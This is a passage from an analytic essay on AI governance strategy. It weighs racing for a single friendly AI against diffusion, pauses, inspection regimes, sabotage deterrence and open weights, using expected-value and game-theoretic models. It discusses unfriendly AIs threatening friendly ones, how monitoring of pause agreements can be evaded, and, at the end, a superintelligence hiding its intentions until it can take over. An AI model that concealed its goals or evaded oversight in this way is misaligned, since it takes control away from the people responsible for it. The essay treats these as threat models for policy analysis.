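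Some people are more hopeful about human rulers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought even a global dictator might create an excellent future. He could ask superintelligent advisers what makes the future valuable and act on their answer. Once he had everything he wanted for himself, he would give up very little by doing good.

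Forethought doubts that most people would behave like this. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and a dictator could do the same with AIs. Wealth has not made people very generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. A dictator who already controlled a galaxy might use its resources to acquire another or to build more shrines to himself.

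How bad his rule would be also depends on how the parts of a good life combine. A dictatorship might score 0.9 each for health, wealth, friendship and knowledge but 0.1 for freedom. Averaging the scores gives that world a value of 0.74, but multiplying them gives less than 0.07, because one serious failure removes most of the value of the rest. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that many moral views are closer to multiplying. This could also lower the value of a many-AI world, which might be free but violent.

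### A certain tenth or a tenth of a chance

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment about a world with many AIs, one AI in ten is friendly. To consider what that world is worth, suppose also that the friendly AIs can protect people and that each AI holds an equal share of the world's resources.

A large population of AIs then gives people a tenth of the future for certain, while a single AI gives them a one in ten chance at all of it. If value grows in proportion to resources, both are worth 0.1. But most people gain less from each extra unit of a good the more they have. If value instead grows as the square root of the share, four times the resources are only twice as good. The certain tenth is then worth √0.1, or about 0.32. The one in ten chance at everything is still worth 0.1, a tenth of the full value of 1.

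The share is certain only if there are many AIs and they succeed or fail independently. With ten independent AIs, there is a 35 per cent chance that none is friendly, and the average value falls to about 0.25. If they all succeed or fail together, the average value falls to 0.1, the same as with a single AI.

### A threshold that allows for conflict

Wars and other conflicts among the AIs could use up much of this advantage. Let q be the fraction of the many-AI world's value that conflict destroys, and suppose that friendly AIs hold a share of 1 − p. With the square-root rule, diffusion is worth

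(1 − q)√(1 − p).

Racing for a friendly single winner is worth 1 − p, as before. Diffusion is better when

(1 − q)√(1 − p) > 1 − p.

Dividing both sides by √(1 − p) and squaring gives

(1 − q)² > 1 − p,

which is the same as

p > 1 − (1 − q)².

Under the square-root rule, if conflict destroys 20 per cent of what people value, diffusion is better when the chance of catastrophe is above 36 per cent. If conflict destroys half, the threshold is 75 per cent, and if it destroys 90 per cent, the threshold is 99 per cent. The last threshold matches the common claim that diffusion makes sense only when catastrophe is almost certain. If "almost certain" means 95 per cent, someone who accepts both the rule and the claim must expect conflict to destroy at least 78 per cent of what people value. Someone who accepts the rule but expects less destruction should favour diffusion at a lower chance of catastrophe.

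Here the value of diffusion, D, varies with p. With q at 50 per cent, D falls from 0.45 when p is 20 per cent to 0.16 when p is 90 per cent. The value of racing falls further, from 0.8 to 0.1, so diffusion becomes the better choice when p is 90 per cent. The earlier worry that diffusion would lose its advantage just when people most needed it therefore does not apply to this case, although it would if the AIs all failed together.

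The threshold also depends on what conflict destroys. The formula assumes that conflict removes a fraction q of the value itself, as when a war kills people or leaves them living in fear. If the AIs only waste a fraction q of everyone's resources, diffusion is worth √((1 − q)(1 − p)), and it is better whenever p is above q. Wasting half the resources then gives a threshold of 50 per cent instead of 75, because people with diminishing returns lose less than half the value when they lose half their resources.

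Fear of a human ruler lowers the threshold further. If that fear applies only to a single winner, racing is worth W(1 − p), and the threshold becomes 1 − ((1 − q)/W)², or zero if that is negative. When q is 60 per cent, the threshold is 84 per cent if W is 1 but only 36 per cent if W is 0.5.

The square root is one possible rule. The next table shows how the threshold changes if value grows faster or slower with the share of resources, x.

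| How value grows | Value of a certain tenth | Threshold if q = 20% | Threshold if q = 50% | Threshold if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very slowly (x to the power 0.1) | 0.79 | 22% | 54% | 92% |
| As the square root of x | 0.32 | 36% | 75% | 99% |
| Almost in proportion (x to the power 0.9) | 0.13 | 89% | 99.9% | About 100% |
| In proportion to x | 0.10 | Always race | Always race | Always race |

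In the top row, the threshold is close to q because even a small share is nearly enough. The bottom row has no threshold because, before any fighting, a guaranteed share is worth the same as a chance of that size at getting everything. Any loss from conflict therefore makes racing better, even when p is 99 per cent. So two people who agree on every fact about AI can still choose opposite strategies.

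### People alive now

Someone who mainly wants a long, healthy and prosperous life for herself and the people she knows belongs near the top of the table. An advanced economy could provide this with a tiny part of its resources. In a many-AI world, she would mainly care whether conflicts would kill her. If she thinks those conflicts have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that friendly AIs would otherwise look after people, her threshold is about 20 per cent. The surveyed researchers' mean estimate of 18 per cent is just below it.

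Concern for living people can also make great risks seem acceptable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without a great medical advance. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting from this standpoint. For example, suppose a person has 40 years left without advanced AI and would have 400 with a friendly one. To maximise her expected years of life, she should accept up to a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the value of a life grows as the square root of its length, she should accept up to 68 per cent.

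That is an argument for building advanced AI, which both racing and diffusion would do. It favours one over the other mainly if one would get there sooner. For example, having every laboratory publish its discoveries immediately might be safer than a race, but if it delayed advanced AI by four years, some people would die of old age before it arrived. Old or ill people therefore have more reason than the young to accept a faster, riskier strategy.

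In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more complex view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament" that represents several ethical theories. Critics still object to where this standpoint leads. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent. He also has a personal stake in caution, since he is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

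### All future generations

People who give equal weight to everyone who might ever live are more likely to belong at the bottom of the table. On a total utilitarian view, for example, a second happy galaxy adds as much value as the first. Forethought points out that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. On this view, comfort in one tenth of the future cannot make up for losing the other nine tenths to unfriendly AIs.

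Someone can care about future generations and still reject this view. She might think there is a limit to how much good humanity can add, and that a few flourishing star systems would come close to it. Returns to resources would then diminish strongly, and she could prefer diffusion at a fairly low p. This argument requires the limit to apply to humanity's own contribution. Forethought notes that if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's part of the total is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources.

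The bottom row also assumes that a friendly single winner would be worth 1, which a person with such demanding values may doubt. The best possible future would require the winner to use nearly all the resources in almost exactly the right way. The philosopher William MacAskill initially put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent after working through the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*. Suppose someone thinks that a well-meaning winner would achieve only 5 per cent of what she values, but that AIs sharing her exact aims would hold a tenth of a divided world. She would prefer diffusion at any p if conflict destroyed less than half of that tenth's value.

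She might instead conclude that she should race to put her own values in charge. Forethought argues that this conclusion rests on the bleak assumption that no two kinds of mind would come to agree about ethics, however long they reflected. If people, aliens and AIs would all tend to agree, ordinary work on making the future go well would achieve more than seeking power. The common belief that humans would agree with one another but not with AIs is harder to defend if the best future is a very narrow target, because the tastes humans share are too vague to lead them all to it.

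Whether values converge affects the choice between a human ruler and an unfriendly AI. If nobody's values converge, a human ruler's use of distant galaxies may be almost as worthless to other people as an AI's. If everyone's values converge, including the AI's, the AI's use may be nearly as good as the human's. In both cases, someone who cares mainly about how those galaxies are used has less reason to prefer the human ruler than someone who mainly wants living people to survive.

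### Several outlooks at once

People with different moral outlooks might also divide the future between them. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, people with ordinary values turn the Milky Way into the world they want, and a smaller group of total utilitarians takes every other galaxy, so each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. The groups can trade because they want different things, and superintelligent negotiators might find many such bargains and make them binding.

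A bargain of this kind can be better than a gamble even for people who consider twice the resources twice as valuable. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) imagines that only "duck-like" things are valuable, but nobody knows whether this means walking like a duck or quacking like one. An AI built to promote one of these at random has a 50 per cent chance of creating something worthless. An AI built to promote both might find a design that does each nearly as well as possible. If the design achieved 90 per cent of what was possible on each, it would guarantee 90 per cent of the maximum value, compared with an average of 50 per cent from choosing at random.

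Such combinations are not always possible. People who worship different gods may find it harder to share a temple than to trade with someone who cares mostly about forests. Forethought also expects people with many different outlooks to compete for distant galaxies, because anyone rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants will turn to wants that can never be fully satisfied. It guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people who always want more resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up only about one in a hundred of that group.

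The possibility of compromise between people with different moral views seems at first to favour diffusion, because people without power have nothing to trade. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to compromise for this reason. A small ruling group may not include anyone with the right moral view, and nobody outside the group can bargain for it.

But dividing power also makes threats possible. An AI that cares nothing for people could demand resources from a friendly AI and make people suffer if it refused. A friendly single winner would have no rival to threaten it. Suppose that value follows the square-root rule, and that suffering follows the same rule but is subtracted. Friendly control of a tenth of the world is worth 0.32, but the total falls to 0.22 if carried-out threats turn 1 per cent of all resources into suffering. At 5 per cent it falls to 0.09, which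 is slightly worse than a one in ten chance of a friendly single winner. If the friendly AIs gave in every time, nobody would suffer, but they might lose most of their share.

A single winner could provide some of the benefits of compromise without this danger. Bostrom suggests giving one AI a mixture of values instead of relying on a single specification. Where human values need few resources, he thinks giving them some weight may matter more than excluding all other values. The mixture must leave out anything cruel, and it would help less with values that can always be better satisfied with more resources.

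This would make racing more attractive to people outside the winning project, but only if the project's owners chose to include them. A company or government with an obedient AI could leave the mixture out, or promise it and change its mind after winning. Under diffusion, people with different values could pursue them without the owners' permission, as long as they could defend what they had.

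## Stopping, waiting and sharing only some things

Racing and spreading the capability both end with somebody building advanced AI. Someone who thinks the first such system will almost certainly be catastrophic could instead try to stop anyone from building it until people know how to make it safe. The common claim that near-certain catastrophe favors spreading the capability leaves out this option.

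Suppose, for illustration, that p is 95 per cent and D is 0.1. Racing is worth 0.05, so diffusion is the better of the two. But suppose governments could also attempt a pause, which has a 30 per cent chance of holding, and that safety research during the pause would cut the risk to 40 per cent. The pause is then worth at least

0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

This counts every failed pause as a catastrophe. If people could still turn to diffusion after a failure, the pause would be worth 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.25.

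Diffusion therefore makes sense as a last resort only if stopping is also unlikely to work. Even if a failed pause is always fatal, diffusion is the best choice here only if the pause has less than a one in six chance of holding.

The 40 per cent figure matters as much as the chance that the pause holds. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes the same figure from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development goes at full speed, and at about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both numbers are judgements, and someone more pessimistic could reject them. If years of research would cut the risk only from 95 to 90 per cent, a pause with a 30 per cent chance of holding might be worth as little as 0.03, and diffusion could again be the better choice.

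A ban that lasted forever would also have some value, because people would go on living much as they do now. Someone who values that outcome at 0.2 would value a permanent ban with a 60 per cent chance of holding at 0.12 or more. But a person who expects advanced AI to cure ageing or settle other galaxies might value life without it at almost nothing by comparison.

### Whether states would choose to stop

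Critics of a moratorium often accept that every state would be better off if all stopped, but object that each would gain by carrying on while the others paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* illustrates it with simple payoffs. Two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

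The essay then lowers two of the payoffs. The payoff when both states race falls from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research, legislation and diplomacy. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not. But it still loses nothing by racing, and it gains 1 if the rival turns out to be racing too, so a cautious government would still race. Holding back is the better response to a rival that holds back only if racing alone is worth less than 3.

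Katzke and Futerman argue that it is worth much less. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could overpower a great power's armed forces. If so, losing control of it would be fatal to the state that built it. A rival that shared the assumption might attack the project before it finished, and the few people in charge of a successful project could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

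The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* replaces these payoffs with quantities people can debate. A state gets 1 if it builds superintelligence safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which makes its AI safe but slows the state down. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states and shows how large C must be before each will pause.

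| Conditions | C needed to pause if the other pauses | C needed to pause even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each does whatever it expects the other to do. In a winner-takes-all race, a leader who considers defeat by a rival as bad as extinction has a C of zero and will always race. Much of the disagreement about moratoriums may come from different views of how bad defeat is compared with extinction.

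When one state is ahead, the other may race even if the leader pauses. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both followed the same strategy, with other conditions as in the top row. If C is 2, the leader will pause even if its rival races, because it still has a good chance of winning. The trailing state will race, because skipping precautions is its best hope of overtaking. It would pause only if C were above about 3.6.

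The common claim concerns dangers far greater than 15 per cent. If racing carried an 80 per cent risk, the same formulas imply that two equal states in the top row would each pause if the other did, even with C at zero. But neither would pause while the other raced unless C were above about 370, because in this model a state that accepts so much risk moves so fast that a pausing rival would almost never win. A very high p therefore makes an agreement attractive to both sides, but it would depend entirely on trust. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that a greater hazard can help firms hold back together.

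The model may overstate the benefit of pausing, because it assumes that a state's full precautions remove all risk. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, precautions might still leave a large risk, and only a ban on building it would remove the risk as the pause does in the model.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

States that would keep an agreement still need evidence that others are keeping it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. On these numbers, a treaty would change the decision if inspections cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, even if they could not rule it out.

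Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres that satellites can see. They also discuss why arms control is rare: an inspection thorough enough to prove a state is complying may also expose its military secrets. Governments could reduce that risk by keeping the computers that train new models apart from those that run military AI. But if developers learned to train advanced models on many small, scattered machines, cheating would be much harder to detect.

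Others doubt that states would accept inspections or respect the results. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt. It expects each side to carry on because it fears the other's secret work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the full text of a possible treaty and acknowledges its drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The version published in July 2026 says that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that they lack the political will.

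An agreement that begins well may also weaken over time. In Gan's model, two countries stop improving their AI but keep accumulating chips, so a country that secretly resumes work can catch up faster in the second year of a pause than in the first. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, because four-fifths of its progress had come from ideas spreading from the leader, and that source fades as the gap closes. If it resumed two years later, it would need only 5.7 months.

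The leader must discover the cheating and respond within that time. As the time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the countries would never agree. An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with equal computing power, because a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The inputs are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a treaty would last longer if it also limited chip production.

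These periods are short compared with the delays reformers propose. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the version Gan tests, the countries agree in 2029, halt AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it five years later.

The proposal also combines a pause with spreading AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises it as a verified slowdown with openness about research and wide diffusion of AI. Under such a plan, many people would hold capable systems, but nobody would build anything above an agreed limit. This would give some protection against concentrated power without creating a thousand separate chances of a catastrophe. The limit would have to be low enough that the permitted systems could not cause one.

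### Stopping a rival by sabotage

States that cannot agree might still stop one another by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first. Each state would expect its rivals to disable any AI project aimed at dominating the world, so it would have little reason to start one. The rivals could begin with spying and secret tampering, go on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power supplies, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres. Burying the machines would take several extra years and give only partial protection, because insiders and hackers could still get at them.

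Deterrence appeals mainly because it needs no treaty. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to accept inspections, because a developer that can show its data centre serves only ordinary customers is less likely to be a target. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states say in advance what they would attack and how, and that they build large data centres far from cities.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that this is unlikely to last. Better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the number of machines a dangerous project needs, until there is no large data centre to attack. Leading projects may also defend their computers so well that only missiles could stop them, and a government that misjudged what was happening inside one building could then start a war. The threat also fails to deter a government that does not realise it exists. But racing has its own risk of war,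 so the danger of escalation is not by itself a reason to race.

Whether to accept that danger depends on how much deterrence improves the chance that a pause holds. Suppose it raises that chance in the opening example from 30 to 50 per cent, but brings a 10 per cent risk of a war that destroys everything of value. The pause is then worth at least 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.27, compared with 0.18 without deterrence. Deterrence would be worth having as long as the risk of such a war stayed below 40 per cent.

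Sabotage works only against a small number of known projects. If a thousand groups held the weights of an advanced AI, a state could not disable them all, and many would have no country it could retaliate against. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore combines deterrence among great powers with strict efforts to keep dangerous models and chips from everyone else. This would allow several AI powers to exist without giving the capability away. Spreading advanced AI first would make it much harder to stop later.

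### Which things to share

Developers can also share some of what they know and keep the rest private. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) distinguishes several kinds of openness and judges each by its effect on two problems: making AI do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to serve the common good.

He considers openness about safety methods clearly good if it does not reveal too much else. It helps at almost any value of p because it makes other people's AIs safer whichever strategy they follow. In the earlier example of a race with even odds, the chosen project had a 30 per cent risk and its rival 80 per cent, so racing was worth 0.45. If the chosen project published methods that cut the rival's risk to 50 per cent, racing would be worth 0.6. Diffusion would also be safer, since the recipients could use the same methods. If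 p is almost zero, or so high that no known method works, publishing would do little good or harm. Outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, since developers get less feedback about safety and can more easily fool themselves about it.

The proviso matters because a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably may also speed up the race and would not reassure people who mainly fear the AI's owners.

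Bostrom also favours openness about a project's goals and who governs it. This openness directs support to projects whose aims many people share, and it can reduce enmity between competitors without speeding up anyone's work. But a project with bad intentions can also publish admirable goals.

Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. If governments and the public know what the best systems can do, they can prepare for them, and governments can tell when to intervene. But competitors can use the same information to see how close the race is, which in Armstrong's model makes them take more risks.

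Bostrom is most concerned about publishing science and source code because, as Alexander had argued, this uses up the lead that a careful developer needs. Some controls might have to wait until the rest of the AI is finished, so the developer would need that lead at the very end. It might also want to use a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which it could do only if nobody were close behind.

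How much publishing today's discoveries would tighten the final race depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it is decades away, publishing them makes little difference because they will have spread by then anyway. A project could be open early and closed later, but Bostrom notes that this would sacrifice one of the main reasons for openness, because people cannot rely on a promise to share the final system if the developer is free to stop sharing.

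### Choices that nobody can reverse

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but nobody can recall them once they are published. This is a reason to wait, even when publishing looks beneficial on current evidence.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do 10 units of good if it is harmless and 30 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that there is a 20 per cent chance it is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of

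0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is harmless or dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a harmless model from 10 to 9. The developer would then publish only if the model was harmless, for an expected value of 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. Even poor tests might be enough. Waiting would be better than publishing at once if the tests detected more than about 13 per cent of dangerous models and never flagged a harmless one.

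A single winner's victory is just as hard to reverse. A friendly winner might choose to give power back, but if the winner turned out not to be friendly, people could not correct the mistake. Someone unsure about p therefore has reason to delay the final step of either strategy, whether that is releasing an advanced AI's weights or using one to disable every rival.

Keeping AI private leaves both choices open only to the developer. Members of the public who want to wait for evidence have to trust the developer to publish later if the evidence favours it, even though publishing would then mean giving up enormous power. Waiting also brings the harms described earlier, including the deaths of people whom advanced AI might have saved. In a close race, a competitor may make the decision for everyone while the developer waits for evidence.

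### When one developer can decide for everyone

Because one release is enough, whoever is most mistaken may end up deciding whether to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everybody wants what is best for all. If several people can each take a step that affects the whole group, and each acts on her own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is good for the group.

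Suppose ten developers could each publish the weights of an advanced AI. All of them value diffusion at 0.4, so each will publish if it thinks p is above 60 per cent. The correct figure on the available evidence is 40 per cent, so none of them should publish. But each developer's estimate contains an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each developer therefore has about a 16 per cent chance of estimating p at above 60 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82 per cent.

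A majority vote would reduce that chance to about 0.2 per cent. If the developers could not consult one another, each could instead demand stronger evidence before publishing. If each published only when its own estimate was above about 82 per cent, the chance of a mistaken release would fall back to 16 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to launching an untested AI in a race, except that the optimists determine the outcome. Suppose the correct risk is again 40 per cent, and each of ten developers will launch if it thinks the risk is below 20 per cent. The chance that at least one launches is again 82 per cent. A supporter of racing who uses the average developer's estimate of p may therefore underestimate the danger, because the developer that launches first is likely to be one that underestimated it.

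Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that they concede history does not clearly support it. Individuals who defied a consensus have sometimes been right, and a group whose members all make the same error gains nothing from a vote. But the objection is weaker when the act is permanent, as publishing is. A lone developer who wrongly refuses to publish usually causes only a delay, because somebody else can publish later.

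### When to stop publishing

Two well-known comments on openness, made ten years apart, differ on what should lead people to share less. In January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk a link to Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world. The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. He argued that if there was a hard takeoff, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He thought sharing everything was right in the short term because it helped recruit researchers.

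On this view, a developer stops publishing because it predicts danger, before any harm has occurred. This protects people only if the developer and its competitors all recognise in time when to stop. If ten developers each plan to stop as advanced AI approaches, the one that expects it latest will go on publishing after the others have stopped.

Alexander has since become less worried about openness. In July 2026 a group of companies published a letter in favour of open weights, and 235 companies had signed it by the time Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*. Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he was neutral. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but he would not spend political effort on banning them in advance. He argues that governments rarely act against a danger until it has hurt somebody,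 and then act strongly, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

He thinks hacking can wait, since a wave of expensive attacks would lead to a ban long before civilisation collapsed. He is more worried about biological weapons but reaches the same conclusion. Most past attempts by terrorists killed nobody, and AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. A small attack would then provoke a response before a large one was possible.

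As he acknowledges, attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack in between. Suppose the effectiveness of AI-assisted attacks doubled every month and attempts came once a year on average. Attacks would go from twice to a thousand times as effective in nine months, with a 47 per cent chance of no attempt in that time. A ban would also leave every published model in circulation, so it would come soon enough only if none of them could already be used for something much worse than the attack that prompted it.

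Like other critics of OpenAI's plan, Alexander had imagined that advanced AI would be an algorithm that could leak, and that anybody who had it could become a leading developer. His earlier objection depended on this view, which he no longer holds. The critics did not foresee how much computing power training would take. Today, people who download an open model can use it but mostly cannot improve on it. Alexander also estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give their developers time to prepare if an open model with the same abilities was going to be dangerous. By December 2026, the measured gap was about three months in general ability, though longer in computer security.

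This is a good reason to treat the release of today's models differently from the release of plans for a superintelligence. It is a much weaker reason to publish the weights of an advanced AI, because such a system could improve itself for any government or company with enough chips. Alexander's case for waiting does not extend to that stage. He makes an exception for a takeover by a superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no smaller incident beforehand to react to.
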